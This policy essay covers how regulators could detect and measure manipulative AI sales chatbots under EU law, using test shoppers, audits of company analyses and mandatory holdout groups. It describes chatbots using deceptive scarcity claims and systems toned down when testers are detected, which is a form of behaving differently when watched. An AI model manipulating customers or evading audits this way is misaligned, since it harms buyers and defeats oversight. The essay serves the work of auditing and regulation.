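The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The main ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

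A holdout group tests the second condition. In the camping shop's three-group test, the instruction to sell led about ten of every 10,000 visitors to make a purchase they wouldn't otherwise have made. The test can't show which ten, but a regulator might not need to know if all of them are likely to suffer the same harm. The last condition, significant harm, is harder to meet. Buying an unnecessary tent would rarely qualify, though taking out a ruinous loan could.

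The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the developers of the most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the signatories, which must assess four risks: "harmful manipulation", cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The manipulation risk mainly concerns influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, especially through long conversations in which people can't tell that someone is trying to influence them. It would seldom include a shop's chatbot, but might include a general-purpose assistant that covertly favours a candidate.

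Developers' own policies differ on persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk in that category. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches that threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result.

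OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since a company can prevent misuse of a persuasive model more easily by monitoring its use than by measuring its persuasiveness in advance. The weak link between paid experiments and real effects also supports this argument. But relying on monitoring means the evidence on persuasion comes mostly from usage records that only OpenAI can see, which makes outside access more important. By signing the code, OpenAI also committed to assessing manipulation for the EU, whatever its own framework tracks.

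The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues explains how a developer might test for manipulation before release. Its nine experiments compared a model told to use particular manipulative tactics with one that had only a covert goal and instructions not to deceive. The researchers measured the tactics the model used and the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. They accept that their tests can't show the "significant harm" that the AI Act requires, because causing such harm to participants would be unethical.

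If a chatbot on a loan site has already talked people into debt they can't repay, an analyst can use company records to measure the harm without causing more of it. But someone outside the company has to be able to check the result.

### Sending in test shoppers

No law described here expressly requires a company to report how many extra sales its chatbot causes. Three kinds of audit could give outsiders some of the missing evidence:

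| Audit | What it can show | Main cost | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test shoppers | What the chatbot writes | Testers' time | Treat suspected testers more gently |
| Rerunning the company's analysis | Whether a result follows from the records | Specialists' and engineers' time | Offer only flattering analyses |
| Required holdout group | How many extra sales the chatbot causes | Lost sales | Give the holdout group worse service |

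Test shoppers pose as customers and record their chats. A consumer group can start immediately because this requires no permission to access data. If the AI falsely claims in one chat in 100 that the last tent is about to sell, a sample of 300 chats has about a 95% chance of including at least one such claim. Paying testers £12 an hour for 300 ten-minute chats would cost £600, plus the cost of checking the transcripts.

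Test shoppers can record a chatbot's attempts to persuade but can't measure their effects. The results of Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot whose transcripts are full of manipulative tactics might still sell nothing. Test shoppers are best at finding conduct that is wrong whether or not it works. For example, EU consumer law already bans sellers from rushing customers by falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon.

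A company could cheat an audit by identifying testers, who often have new accounts and no past orders, and giving them a less persuasive chatbot. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Even an honest company's chatbot may treat testers differently if it adapts to each customer's history. Auditors can partly solve both problems by recruiting real customers with old accounts, or by comparing testers' chats with chats that customers donate.

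Trade secrecy and privacy are weak objections to audits by test customers, because any customer can read the chatbot's replies and the testers are the only customers in the transcripts. Companies have a stronger objection to automated testers, which could send thousands of fake chats that cost money and distort the shop's conversion rate. Auditors can limit the number of chats and tell the company afterwards which ones to delete from its data.

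### Rerunning the company's analysis

An auditor with the raw records can check whether a claimed effect is right. This would include confirming that customers were randomly assigned, counting refunds and matching orders to the company's accounts. Such an audit could settle the doubts about Tannenbaum's trial, including how his two methods produced identical results. It might also have revealed that data on half of Facebook's American users were missing.

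An audit takes skilled people weeks or months, and the company's engineers have to explain how the data work. The $11 million Facebook spent on Social Science One is a poor guide to the cost of an audit, because Facebook had to prepare data for release to many researchers. The data need much less preparation when an auditor works on the company's own servers.

The company's best way to cheat is to control what the auditor checks. It could run 20 tests and show the auditor only the one with the smallest effect, count refunds for only a week, or avoid running a test that might look bad. The auditor should get a list of every test, choose some at random, and draw the data directly from the company's systems. These steps won't help if the company never had a holdout group.

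Auditors may also go easy on the companies that pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy on a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A regulator could fund chatbot audits the same way, whereas Article 37 has the company choose and pay its auditor.

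Trade secrecy is a more serious objection to this audit, because the auditor might see the chatbot's instructions, profit margins and unreleased tests. Financial auditors already keep similar information confidential. A contract could also ban the auditor from advising competitors for a few years, though this may leave few qualified firms. To protect privacy, the company can replace names with random codes and let only totals leave its servers. Transcripts are harder to protect, so the auditor should read them only when a question requires it, such as whether the "neutral" assistant was actually neutral.

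### Requiring a holdout group

A regulator could instead require large companies to withhold their sales chatbot from a small random group of customers and report the difference in conversion rates between that group and other customers. Of the three audits, only this one would produce evidence that doesn't already exist.

Suppose a retailer has a million visitors and withholds its selling assistant from a random 5% of them. If the assistant works as well as it did in the camping shop's three-group example, those 50,000 people will place about 150 fewer orders than they would have with it. At $20 profit per order, the retailer loses $3,000 in profit. The test could reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.18 percentage points, so it could detect the assistant's full effect of 0.3 points.

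Measuring the effect of the instruction to sell is harder, because the selling assistant raised conversion only 0.1 percentage points more than the neutral one. If 5% of visitors got the neutral assistant, the retailer would need about 3.6 million visitors to detect the difference. It would lose only about 180 orders, so the main obstacle is the number of visitors required. The rule therefore makes sense for marketplaces and large retailers, but is pointless for a shop with 20,000 visitors a month.

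There are several ways to cheat:

- A company that wanted to impress investors could exaggerate the lift by telling the holdout group that nobody is available.
- A company worried about regulators could make the chatbot gentler while the test is running, or move the sales pressure into emails that both groups get.
- It could report one average for all products, which would hide a pushy chatbot on the loan page behind thousands of harmless chats about socks.

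A permanent holdout group would make it harder for a company to look less persuasive by toning down its AI during an audit, since the company would have to keep the AI toned down all year. The regulator should also define the neutral service used for comparison, require separate figures for riskier products, and subtract refunds from sales.

Companies will object that their sales lift is commercially valuable. A rival that learns a chatbot raises sales by 15% will want one too, and a supplier might raise its price. The regulator can keep each company's figure confidential and publish only ranges, or wait a year before publishing. EU authorities have already required Google to share far more under a separate competition law. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records of searches. Those records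 help competitors directly, whereas competitors would learn little about how to build a better chatbot from a year-old sales lift.

Privacy is mainly a problem when the figures cover small groups, such as customers over 80 who bought insurance. For these groups, the company would have to combine several years of figures or add random errors. Customers might also object to being in an experiment, but companies already run such tests without asking, and the holdout group would still get help from a neutral assistant.

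The strongest objection is that a high lift doesn't prove wrongdoing. A chatbot that explains pensions clearly might sell many more of them, and a rule that treated lift as a sign of manipulation would punish it for being useful. Regulators should use lift to decide which chatbots to examine next, perhaps starting with those that have both a large lift over the neutral assistant and many refunds.
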